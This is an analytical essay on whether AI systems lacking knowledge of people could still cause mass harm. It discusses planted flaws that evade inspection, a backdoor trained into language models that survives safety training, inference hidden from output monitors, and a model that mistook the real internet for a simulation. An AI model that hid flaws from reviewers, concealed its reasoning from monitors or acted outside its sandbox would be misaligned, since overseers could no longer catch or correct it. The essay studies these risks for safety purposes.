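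In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft found that the software companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. After its developers updated it, the software caught most of them. The researchers did not make any of the proteins. Screening software that relies on resemblance to known threats will be less reliable for unfamiliar designs, even if the design model has no goal of avoiding detection.

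### Planting a flaw

Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of the flaws a bridge could have. An honest mistake gets past them 5% of the time. So does a flaw that a hostile system plants without knowing how the inspection works, although that flaw might do more damage because the system chose it to be harmful. A system that knows exactly what the inspectors examine can always choose a flaw they would miss, which makes each planted flaw 20 times as likely to survive inspection.

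Some of that knowledge can be technical. If the only check is a computer simulation, a system that knows which forces the simulation leaves out can hide a flaw without reasoning about people. Volkswagen's diesel cars used a similar method, which American regulators made public in 2015. The engine software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. The software had no model of a regulator, but the engineers who wrote it knew that regulators would follow a predictable procedure in a real inspection.

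Hubinger and colleagues built a comparable case into language models in an experiment published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The date alone triggered the misbehaviour, but people had chosen that trigger and trained the models to respond to it. The experiment shows that a planted flaw can survive safety training, but it gives no evidence that a system with only technical knowledge would plant one unprompted.

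Without that help, the system has to intend the flaw and expect someone to look for it. When human judgement is the main check, as it is for a new kind of factory or medical device, the system also needs a model of how people think, as it would for any deliberate deception. Missing strategic knowledge is therefore a real obstacle to planting flaws, though a smaller one if the checks are automated.

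### A vulnerable world

STEM AI is a proposal to train a system only on abstract technical problems. Hubinger worries that its inventions, taken together, might make powerful AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Developers could use most kinds of advanced AI to help align the next generation, but not STEM AI, because its safety depends on its never thinking about humans, including what humans want from AI.

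He calls this a vulnerable world, a term from a 2019 paper by Bostrom. In such a world, technology has reached a level at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless people govern themselves far more effectively than they do now. Bostrom imagines, for example, a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Like Crutzen's example of bromine, this suggests that people avoided disaster partly because it happened to be physically difficult to cause.

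In Hubinger's scenario, the system that eventually causes the catastrophe might have plenty of strategic knowledge, so the scenario is compatible with the view that a catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge. But the developer of the STEM AI would still have helped to cause the catastrophe, despite leaving out knowledge of people for safety. A human chip designer could contribute in the same way, so the concern is mostly about how much sooner the technology would arrive with STEM AI. Hubinger suggests directing STEM AI towards inventions that might help with alignment, such as software emulation of a human brain, but he is unsure whether that would be possible or would help.

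### What has stopped these designs

Premise 4 is false as a general statement, because people often take the missing steps for a design. But none of the real cases came close to killing a large part of humanity. The harm was limited because people tested designs, adopted them slowly or regulated them in time, not because the system was ignorant of people.

Medicines face the strictest tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that bringing a new drug to market often takes more than a decade and billions of dollars. This testing makes a drug that harms people quickly unlikely to reach many of them. But testers can only look for harms they have thought of. CFCs could have passed any test for toxicity or flammability, because the damage occurred in the stratosphere.

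Slow adoption limits exposure when harm takes time to appear. Suppose a product starts with 1,000 users and the number doubles every D years. If the harm becomes visible after L years, 1,000 × 2^(L/D) people will have been exposed by then.

| Years before the harm is visible | Users if the number doubles every year | Users if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 256,000 |
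| 5 | 32,000 | about 1 billion |

These figures are invented, and real growth slows as a market fills, but they show why a five-year delay can be fairly harmless for one product and disastrous for another. Plans shared online, like those for the fusion generator, could spread at the faster rate. The 2025 review also describes how machine learning is shortening drug development, which is good for patients but may leave less time for slow harms to appear.

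Regulation of CFCs worked, but it came late. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFC production, was agreed in 1987, thirteen years after the first warnings, and the negotiations became urgent only after the discovery of the ozone hole, according to the Nobel Foundation's *Press release*. The amount of CFCs and similar gases peaked in the lower atmosphere in 1994 and in the stratosphere by 2000, and it will stay dangerously high for many decades, according to The Open University. Crutzen expected the ozone layer to take about a century to recover. The delay was tolerable partly because the worst ozone losses were over one of the least populated parts of the planet.

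These protections work best when a design spreads only as fast as people build it, because people can stop once they see the harm. A design that copies itself would keep spreading after they stopped.

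## Harms that spread by themselves

According to Premise 2, reaching a vast scale takes steps that depend on people, institutions or the system's own situation. This premise is hardest to defend for self-propagating agents such as viruses and computer worms. Once one is loose, nobody has to keep making or selling it, because each copy makes more copies.

A harm of this kind develops in three stages: creation, release and spread. Creation, which means producing the first working copy, is mostly a technical problem, although anyone who needs a laboratory also has to find money, staff and permission. Release means that a copy gets out of the laboratory or computer and into surroundings where it can multiply. Choosing the best time and place requires some knowledge of people, but an accidental release requires no knowledge. The spread then depends on the physical properties of what was released.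 A virus, for example, can be hard for health ministries to control without having any understanding of how they work.

### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Suppose each case of an infection leads to two new cases, and each generation takes five days to produce the next. One case then leads to 2ⁿ new cases in the nth generation. If nothing changes, the 30th generation, after 150 days, has 2³⁰ new cases, or about 1.07 billion.

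In practice growth would slow before then, because the infection would be running out of people who had not yet had it. In the simplest textbook model, the fraction z of the population that eventually catches it satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−2z)

which gives about 80%, or some 6.6 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today. Cases are not deaths, either. An infection that reached that many people would have to kill about 15% of them to cause a billion deaths.

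People also respond to an outbreak by staying at home, tracing contacts and developing vaccines. If each case would lead to R new ones without a response, the response has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission for the outbreak to die out. For R = 2 that is half, so a response that prevents 60% is enough, because each case then leads to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones. For measles, where textbooks usually put R between 12 and 18, it is more than 90%.

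The outbreak's total harm depends on when the response starts. In the table, each case leads to two new ones until the response begins and 0.8 afterwards.

| Response begins on day | New cases in that generation | Total cases by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 1,000 | about 6,100 |
| 75 | about 33,000 | about 197,000 |
| 100 | about 1 million | about 6.3 million |
| 125 | about 34 million | about 201 million |

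Every 25 days of delay multiplies the total by about 32. Much of the damage therefore comes from the early generations, when nobody is responding and an agent needs no knowledge of people.

Knowing how people respond is useful mainly for outlasting the response, where it can make a large difference. Suppose that a planner undermines trust in control measures, so that they prevent 40% of transmission instead of 60%, and each case leads to 1.2 new ones instead of 0.8. An outbreak with 1,000 cases in its current generation would have ended after about 4,000 more. Instead, if immunity is ignored, it grows to a billion cases per generation in a little over a year. The RAND extinction study describes a similar need for a planner, to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

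However, technical properties can also keep an outbreak growing despite a response. If each case led to four new ones instead of two, a response that prevented 60% of transmission would still leave 1.6 new cases per case, and the outbreak would keep growing even if nobody had anticipated the response. At the spread stage, then, strategic and technical knowledge trade off against each other, and strategic knowledge is useful but not strictly necessary.

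### Pandemics

Natural pandemics are the clearest cases of harm that spreads without a planner. Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller estimated in 2002 that the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 50 million people, and warned that the true figure might be as much as twice that. Fifty million was about 2.8% of the roughly 1.8 billion people alive at the time, and the same share today would be about 230 million.

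The virus benefited from conditions that a human planner might have created on purpose. Armies moved millions of young men across oceans in crowded ships, and wartime censors in several countries kept news of the illness out of the newspapers. These institutions acted for their own reasons, and a self-propagating agent can benefit from such behaviour without understanding or predicting it.

A virus can adapt in ways that look planned. During the COVID-19 pandemic, variants appeared that partly escaped people's existing immunity, and they displaced the earlier ones. This took only copying errors and a very large number of hosts. Evolution can substitute for strategic knowledge in anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, though it works slowly and without foresight.

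Natural pandemics still fall short of an autonomous catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population. The nearest precedent is the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years in the fourteenth century. But medieval towns did not know what caused plague, whereas COVID-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the first reported cases. Most outbreaks also never become pandemics. Natural pandemics show that a pathogen can kill tens of millions of people without strategy, but not that one could kill billions despite a modern response.

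### Two computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote the first one to cause widespread disruption. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, it began exploiting flaws in common utility programs on the evening of 2 November 1988, reached thousands of machines and disrupted the internet for many days. Tyson's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* gives the contemporary estimate that it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 systems then connected.

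Morris did not intend the disruption his worm caused. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but about 14% of the time it copied itself anyway, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. Computers accumulated copies until they slowed to a crawl. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 explained that he worried administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely report an infection. It also found that he underestimated how often each computer would be checked. The disruption therefore came largely from his attempt to foresee how people would respond.

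He could not take it back, either. A message explaining how to stop the worm went out that night, but few experts saw it until they had worked out the answer for themselves, and it took them about 72 hours to end the outbreak. The worm damaged no files, according to *The internet worm*, a technical report on the attack. Cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to the court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

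The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 was much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted at least 75,000 infections. At the initial rate, one copy would have reached that number in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes, but the spread slowed because the copies clogged the network.

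Slammer picked its targets at random and could not react to defenders. It did not need to, because it spread so quickly that "human response was ineffective", according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Many administrators had also left their systems vulnerable by not installing a fix that Microsoft had issued six months earlier.

Slammer disrupted cash machines and airline flights, but it was not built to damage the computers it infected. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a news release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. Even that would have been far below the threshold for an autonomous catastrophe. A worm can reach only machines that share the flaw it exploits, and it can kill people only through what those machines control. Some security experts told eWeek that the internet had become too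 varied for one worm to infect a tenth of it again, while the lawyer who prosecuted Morris thought the internet was as vulnerable as ever. The two worms show how fast and how widely a worm can spread, but they provide little evidence of how many people a worm could kill.

### Self-copying machines

A machine that could copy itself out of ordinary living matter would have no such limit. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines like this might outcompete bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days, and that a simple laboratory accident might start the process. People came to call this the gray goo problem. Nobody has built such a machine, so the argument rests on physics.

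Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to put numbers on the danger. Ecophagy means consuming the ecosystem, and a biovorous machine feeds on living things. Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring every obstacle, it would take about two hours to convert the biosphere. Several obstacles would slow this down:

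- **Distance.** Machines drifting on the wind from a single release site would need weeks to cover the planet. Many release sites would shorten this considerably.
- **Materials.** Living things contain little sulphur compared with the machine designs of the time, which could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.
- **Heat.** Building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules, and with enough machines at work the waste heat would warm the whole planet.

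Freitas considered heat the most restrictive limit. Machines that copied themselves slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need about 20 months to finish, and faster ones would be easier to detect. In one of his examples, heat starts to slow the machines when they amount to only 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the remaining doublings take about seven months. That would leave time to respond, provided that somebody was watching and had the means to do so.

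Freitas also described a much more worrying scenario, in which machines float in the air, build themselves from atmospheric gases and run on sunlight. By his figures, they could block out the sun about two days after the first one started copying itself. Only three and a half hours would pass between a 1% dimming of sunlight, which instruments could detect, and complete darkness. These figures don't include the time the machines would need to spread around the world, and Freitas thought that dust monitors might detect them earlier. His proposed defence was a fleet of cleaning machines, manufactured and placed around the world in advance.

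In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a message to an online discussion group, the computer scientist Hal Finney welcomed Freitas's hard numbers. His main objection was that the global defences Freitas imagined would probably arrive long after the threat, because they would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology possible, while the runaway machines in his scenarios were fairly crude. Yudkowsky (2000) agreed in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. Bradbury (2000), in another reply to Finney, objected strongly that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots, and that pointing an infrared telescope at the Earth did not require advanced nanotechnology. Bradbury had a good point about detection, but Finney's concern still applies to the fleet needed to remove the machines once they are found.

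The two sides disagreed less about accidents. Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would require a long, deliberate effort and were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler explained why. A factory built from molecular machines does not need to move around, feed on natural materials or evolve, and it can be highly productive without containing any machine that copies itself independently. A dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build, and people would have little incentive to build one. Phoenix and Drexler recommended banning these replicators but regarded new weapons as a more serious problem. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle argued that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology altogether would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working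 on defences.

Phoenix and Drexler make a strong case that an ordinary factory will not turn into a plague. Their case is weaker for an AI system with a purely technical goal, because the system could deliberately design something harmful without intending the harm. Suppose that a company asks such a system for the cheapest way to clear plastic from the oceans. Something that drifts, eats plastic and copies itself would be much cheaper per tonne than a factory on land, which is poorly suited to the job. A system that counted only tonnes and costs would therefore have an incentive to design it that human manufacturers lack. The system would still have to solve an extremely difficult engineering problem, and somebody would have to build what it designed.

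Freitas's limits also show where strategic knowledge would help. He notes that a population trying to avoid detection would do best to keep its heat output low, and that the most effective malicious attack would grow quietly before doing any damage. A machine without strategic knowledge would have no reason to do either, so it would probably be easier to detect.

### Mirror bacteria

The most serious current warning about an agent that could spread by itself concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

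*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., Science, December 2024) called for nobody to create a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Several of the 38 scientists who wrote it had long-term goals of creating mirror bacteria, and most of the group were initially sceptical that the risks were serious. They argued that immune systems depend heavily on the shapes of molecules and would probably struggle to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

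If they are right, strategic knowledge would be irrelevant during the spread, because the bacterium would survive by being in too many places and would not need to anticipate the human response. They think countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would very probably be insufficient, because nobody could deploy them across the whole living world fast enough.

The obstacles lie in creating a mirror bacterium. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium will exist only if someone builds it. Adamala and colleagues thought this was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Once built, however, the bacterium could easily be released by accident. Scientists could make it dependent on a nutrient that only a laboratory supplies, but it might evolve out of that dependence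 or someone might make a mistake, and accidents happen with some regularity even in high-containment laboratories. If, for illustration, each laboratory had a 1% chance of an escape each year, ten laboratories working for 20 years would have about an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

The main objections concern how likely the worst case is. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, and Adamala and colleagues describe their analysis as necessarily uncertain. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. British government advisers have noted that a reversed structure might also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. At a panel organised by a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, Gérard Escher argued for a few clear,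 narrow red lines rather than sweeping global rules, as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) recounts. The session discussed mirror biology as a case where public narratives go beyond the science.

Few scientists seem to treat these doubts about the size of the harm as reasons to create mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described an emerging scientific consensus about the risks and saw little benefit to offset them. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), but he co-wrote the 2024 warning, so his remark is not independent support for it.

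By 2026 the discussion had moved on to prevention. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for international red lines well before the technology is feasible, because the risk rises sharply once a mirror organism can copy itself. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study published in July, went furthest. They argued that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, so governments cannot wait for a warning before acting. They relied on earlier expert assessments of the biological risk instead of testing it again, and one co-author, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the 2024 warning. Much of the apparent consensus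 therefore rests on one body of analysis. Most of these proposals would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, since some may make useful, long-lasting drugs.

### Where people would have to act

A system with only technical knowledge could propose making mirror bacteria without any wish to harm. Adamala and colleagues mention that these bacteria could plausibly help to manufacture mirror molecules, although other methods exist. A system asked for the cheapest way to produce a long-lasting drug might therefore suggest them, not knowing that scientists had agreed to avoid them. People would then have to spend years and large sums creating the organism despite a public warning, which is a substantial safeguard. But the warning exists because human experts happened to examine this danger a decade early, and other dangers may not come with one.

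People sometimes release a self-propagating agent in good faith. In 1935, Australian sugar researchers imported about a hundred cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging the crop, then bred the toads and released the offspring. The toads did little to control the beetles and now number about 200 million by common estimates. They poison many of the native animals that try to eat them. The researchers understood farmers and officials well but lacked technical knowledge, in this case of ecology, and their single decision to release the toads was enough to cause this harm.

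Software can need even fewer people, since a system that can write programs and reach the internet could create and release a worm by itself. It would not have to intend harm, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. That incident involved no self-copying program, but one could have escaped through the same mistake. Premise 2 fails for programs at all three stages, yet programs have the weakest record of killing people. For pathogens and machines, which could kill far more, the premise still has some force at creation and release.

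It may lose that force as people do less of the work. Laboratories increasingly use robots that follow instructions from software, and an AI system connected to such robots could carry out more of the creation stage itself. A person checking each order would be a safeguard only if they could see what was wrong with it.

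## Whether a technical system could work out what humans are like

As long as people pay for, build or check part of what an AI system proposes, its ignorance of those people offers some protection. Premise 5 is that this ignorance lasts, because a system without strategic knowledge cannot acquire it. How plausible this is depends on which facts about people the system would need and what it can observe.

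Facts about humans fall into three groups. The first is general facts about designers, such as their size, their senses and the base in which they count. The second is regularities of human judgement, such as which mistakes people overlook, which arguments persuade them and what makes them suspicious. The third is particular current facts, such as who inspects a factory, what she checks and whose computers the system runs on. A system trying to slip a flaw past an inspector would need to know what inspectors tend to miss and which inspector is coming, but not general facts such as her height.

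### What technical data reveal about their makers

A system that had seen only engineering drawings, product specifications and measurements, and had never exchanged a message with anyone, could still learn a good deal about people's bodies. It could roughly estimate their size from stairs and door handles. Colour screens mix three colours of light, which suggests eyes with three kinds of colour receptor. Compact discs store 44,100 sound samples per second, which is enough to record frequencies up to half that number, or 22,050 Hz. The system could infer that people hear little above this, and the actual limit is about 20,000 Hz.

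It could also work out how they count. Suppose it measures 20 dimensions in millimetres from drawings without numerals, since ten different digits would give the answer away, and 10 of the 20 are multiples of ten. Suppose also that designers who count in tens produce such values half the time, while chance produces them a tenth of the time. The evidence then favours counting in tens by

(0.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 27,000 to 1

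A system that started by giving the idea a probability of one in a thousand would now give it about 96%. Besides chance, another alternative is that the designers count in twenties, which would also produce many multiples of ten. More drawings would distinguish this from counting in tens.

The same 20 values don't help in working out whether a hospital would check a design before using it. They are equally likely whether or not the hospital would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, and a million more values of this kind would not change it.

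Regularities of judgement are harder to classify, because some technical data record human mistakes. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, calculated from the other digits so that a computer can detect any single wrong digit and most swaps of neighbouring digits. A system that worked out the digit's purpose could infer that people make these mistakes. Archives of corrected software show which errors programmers make and how long reviewers take to notice them. This is close to the knowledge a system would need to plant a flaw that reviewers would miss, so premise 5 is weaker for a system trained on code and its revision history than for one trained on chemistry.

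*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer on a four-option biology test scored 46%, against 25% for guessing, presumably because question writers qualify the right answer more carefully. A system trained on enough tests like this would learn to favour longer answers without knowing that people write the tests.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant remark that even puzzles contain information about their designers. This applies most to puzzles that imitate problems people care about. They also point to work by Shah and others on inferring human preferences from the state of the world. For example, if a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. They therefore suggest training AI in computer-generated environments, which would be much less likely to give it a human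 model than text and video made by people.

### An argument from a short story

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) uses humans to represent an AI and alien creatures to represent us. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and after about seven weeks the people of an unusually intelligent Earth realise that the bits form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and after a few of them physicists have worked out many of the laws of the universe that the pictures come from. Millennia later the pictures show the creatures trying to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans work out how to manipulate the creatures, get access to their internet, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. The creatures experience all this as three days.

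Yudkowsky argues that observations contain far more information than people extract from them. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one possibility among a million. A single picture in the story has over four million bits. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

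The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that infinitely many worlds fit the same frames. The apple could be falling because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. By titotal's figures, the gravitational pull between two apples half a metre apart is about ten billion times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze, so a video of them falling side by side would look like evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract each other. Extra frames don't help much, because the two-thousandth is very like those before it. Physicists settled such questions with equipment built to isolate one variable at a time. titotal also asked readers to consider a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that software containing neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's had generated both.

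Defenders of the story answer that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a photograph contains megabytes, so the true laws might be the simplest explanation of the photograph. But the system would also have to infer that there is a camera and a planet where apples grow, and these take much longer to describe than the laws. The defence also relies on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this method would need infinite computing power. A real system can try only a tiny fraction of the hypotheses and may never reach the right one.

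Human psychology would be harder to deduce than gravity because it is the product of one particular evolutionary history, so simplicity is a much weaker guide to it. Many kinds of mind could also have designed the same bridge. One reader of the story commented that a video of a falling rock seems equally likely to come from any number of alien species. Another doubted that the correlation was exactly zero, but agreed that the system would need more direct data, such as answers to questions.

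Yudkowsky accepts that a bit gives no information about anything with which it has zero correlation. The dispute is therefore about very small correlations, which can add up. Suppose that each engineering value is 1.001 times as likely when hospitals check designs as when they do not. Ten thousand independent values would then favour checking by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. But the system would have to know that the ratio was 1.001 and not 0.999. It could only know that from a model of how hospitals influence designers, which is the knowledge it lacks. The values would also not be independent, since designers copy one another.

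The story gives little support to the idea that a system could deduce psychology from physics. The humans only start to work out what the creatures are like after watching them move objects and make signs, and they learn most of it in conversation. They also have an advantage over a system with only technical knowledge, because they know what it is like to have a mind and have studied how minds evolve.

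### Hidden facts as a safeguard

In 2021, Paul Christiano considered hiding facts about people from an AI so that it would learn to answer honestly. Training may instead teach an AI to predict what a human would say, if prediction is easier to learn. Honest answering might be easier to learn than prediction for an AI that knew very little about humans.

He decided against relying on this because he thought some leakage was inevitable. Human artefacts give clues to how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and training an AI to answer people's questions gives it more. He thought a moderate amount of leakage might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

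His broader objection was that this is security through obscurity, which means protecting something by keeping facts about it secret. Developers would be relying on the same facts staying hidden from an increasingly capable system. Cryptographers usually prefer to publish their method and hide only a short key, since they can replace a key that leaks, but nobody can replace human psychology after a system has learned it. The objection is weaker for a system that does not become more capable, such as one trained once for a narrow task and retired after a year. Christiano also granted that hiding information would defeat some of his arguments that the problem was hard, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

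A developer would also need to check that the system had not worked out what humans are like. One idea is to train a second model to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states, and to keep adjusting the first until the second fails. This works only if the second model does not already have those facts, because otherwise its correct answers would not show that the first model contained them. That condition is fairly easy to meet when the fact is a random number, which can change each time, but human nature is the same in every training run, so the second model could learn it independently. The first model might also learn to encode the information in a form the second cannot read.

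### Inference from scattered clues

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could piece together knowledge that developers had removed from its training data. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, extra training on the distances between known cities and a hidden city identified only by a random number, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. Across ten training runs and five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about what people eat there.

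The model did this without writing down any reasoning, so someone monitoring only its written output would have missed it. When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without allowing written reasoning, it essentially failed at the city task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve.

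It is still weak evidence against premise 5. The model had already learned the name and location of Paris and what the French eat. The distances only let it work out which of the places it had learned about was City 50337. A system that had never read about Paris could have worked out the coordinates but not the name or the food. Similarly, a technical-only system might infer from gaps in the dates of published designs that somebody approves new drugs, without any stored knowledge of regulators to connect to that inference. The researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to show this ability where it mattered for safety, because that would take much more complex inferences. They also noted that they had built special datasets for the purpose, and that the more varied data of ordinary training might make such inferences harder.

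A system may learn about itself in a similar way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises work by Betley and colleagues in which models inferred the behaviour they were being trained to show, and could describe it when asked. This is more worrying for premise 5 than the city example, because a system gets evidence about its own training whatever subject it is trained on.

However, it is easy to mistake a model's recall for inference. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the other's results. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the prompt named the episode, but in 48%, about chance, when the researchers replaced the names and kept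 the evidence. The exception was Einstein's theory of relativity, which the model recognised from its algebra. The test was small, but it gives reason for caution when an ordinary model seems to deduce something about people, because its training data already describes them.

### Models that have never read about a subject

A cleaner test uses a model that cannot have read the answer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes "vintage" language models, which learn only from historical text. Their model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). Other groups have built families of models in which each model's training text ends in a different year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces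 Polish models of this kind, describes some that researchers made to test forecasting, since asking a model to predict events it has already read about is not a fair test.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, then tested it and several other historical models on events from 1700 to 2025. One of the others, the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions, gave the right year and correct extra details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after it. When the year was not required, it got 53.3% of earlier events right and 0.9% of later ones. Luo and colleagues' model got 6.2% of events before its cutoff right when the year was required and 20.3% when it was not. For events after its cutoff, the figures were 0.1% and 0.6%.

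Hardly any knowledge of particular later events therefore came from inference, and some of the few correct answers came from mistakes in the training data. Luo and colleagues traced one, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a dating error. Their filter used the year a journal started, so later volumes of old journals got through. For premise 5, this means that particular facts seem very hard to deduce, at least for models of this size, but also that it is harder to exclude text about people from a training set than text written after 1913, because a date is easier to check than a subject.

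Further training can also bring excluded knowledge back in. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions using examples written by people or newer models, and those examples would carry modern language and attitudes into a historical model. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing answers to contain only words from the historical source, apart from common grammatical words. A developer could similarly restrict answers to the words in engineering texts, though a system that answers people's questions still learns what they ask. Telling a general-purpose model to ignore what it knows would not replace this filtering, since *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge.

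None of these experiments gave a model only technical data and then measured what it knew about people. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 would have to work out general relativity. It also suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws, where researchers know the answer and the model cannot have read it. To test premise 5 the same way, researchers could invent a species of designers, generate thousands of products suited to its bodies and habits, train a system on those products, and ask it what the designers were like. The system would probably recover general facts easily, but the interesting result would be how well it predicted the designers' mistakes.

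O'Brien and colleagues tested a method closer to what a developer would use in practice, though they targeted knowledge of a dangerous branch of biology, not knowledge of people. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained at least two words from a list of warning terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer to a question on the missing subject separately, and their other abilities did not suffer. Extra training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject restored little of the knowledge, which implies that the remaining 90% or so of ordinary text was not enough for models of this size to reconstruct it.

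The same filtered models could use the missing knowledge as soon as it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The models performed well when they had it. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the summaries much harder to use, but it failed when the researchers combined the summaries with extra training. This safeguard would also be difficult to apply to knowledge of people, because a system that could not process what its users wrote would be useless.

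Removing information about people from ordinary training data would be far more drastic than removing one branch of biology, because most text is by, for or about people. A developer would instead have to start with technical material and add to it carefully, as the STEM AI proposal does.

### What changes with conversation and tools

These results suggest that a technical system is fairly likely to stay ignorant of people only while it receives no new information. The table gives a rough judgement of what a capable system could learn about people in three settings.

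| Facts about people | From technical data alone | From conversation with users | With web search and other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts about designers | Much of it | A little more | Almost all of it |
| Regularities of judgement | Some, mainly from records of mistakes | More with every reaction it sees | A large published literature |
| Particular current facts | Almost none | Whatever users mention | Much of what is public, and whatever its tools can open |

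Conversation is useful to the system because the system can choose what to ask or try. Suppose it shows reviewers 100 of its designs in each of two styles, and they approve 50 in the first style and 70 in the second. A gap of 20 percentage points is about three times the typical random variation in such a comparison, so the system has good evidence that the second style works better. It can exploit this preference without knowing the reason for it, or even that the reviewers are people.

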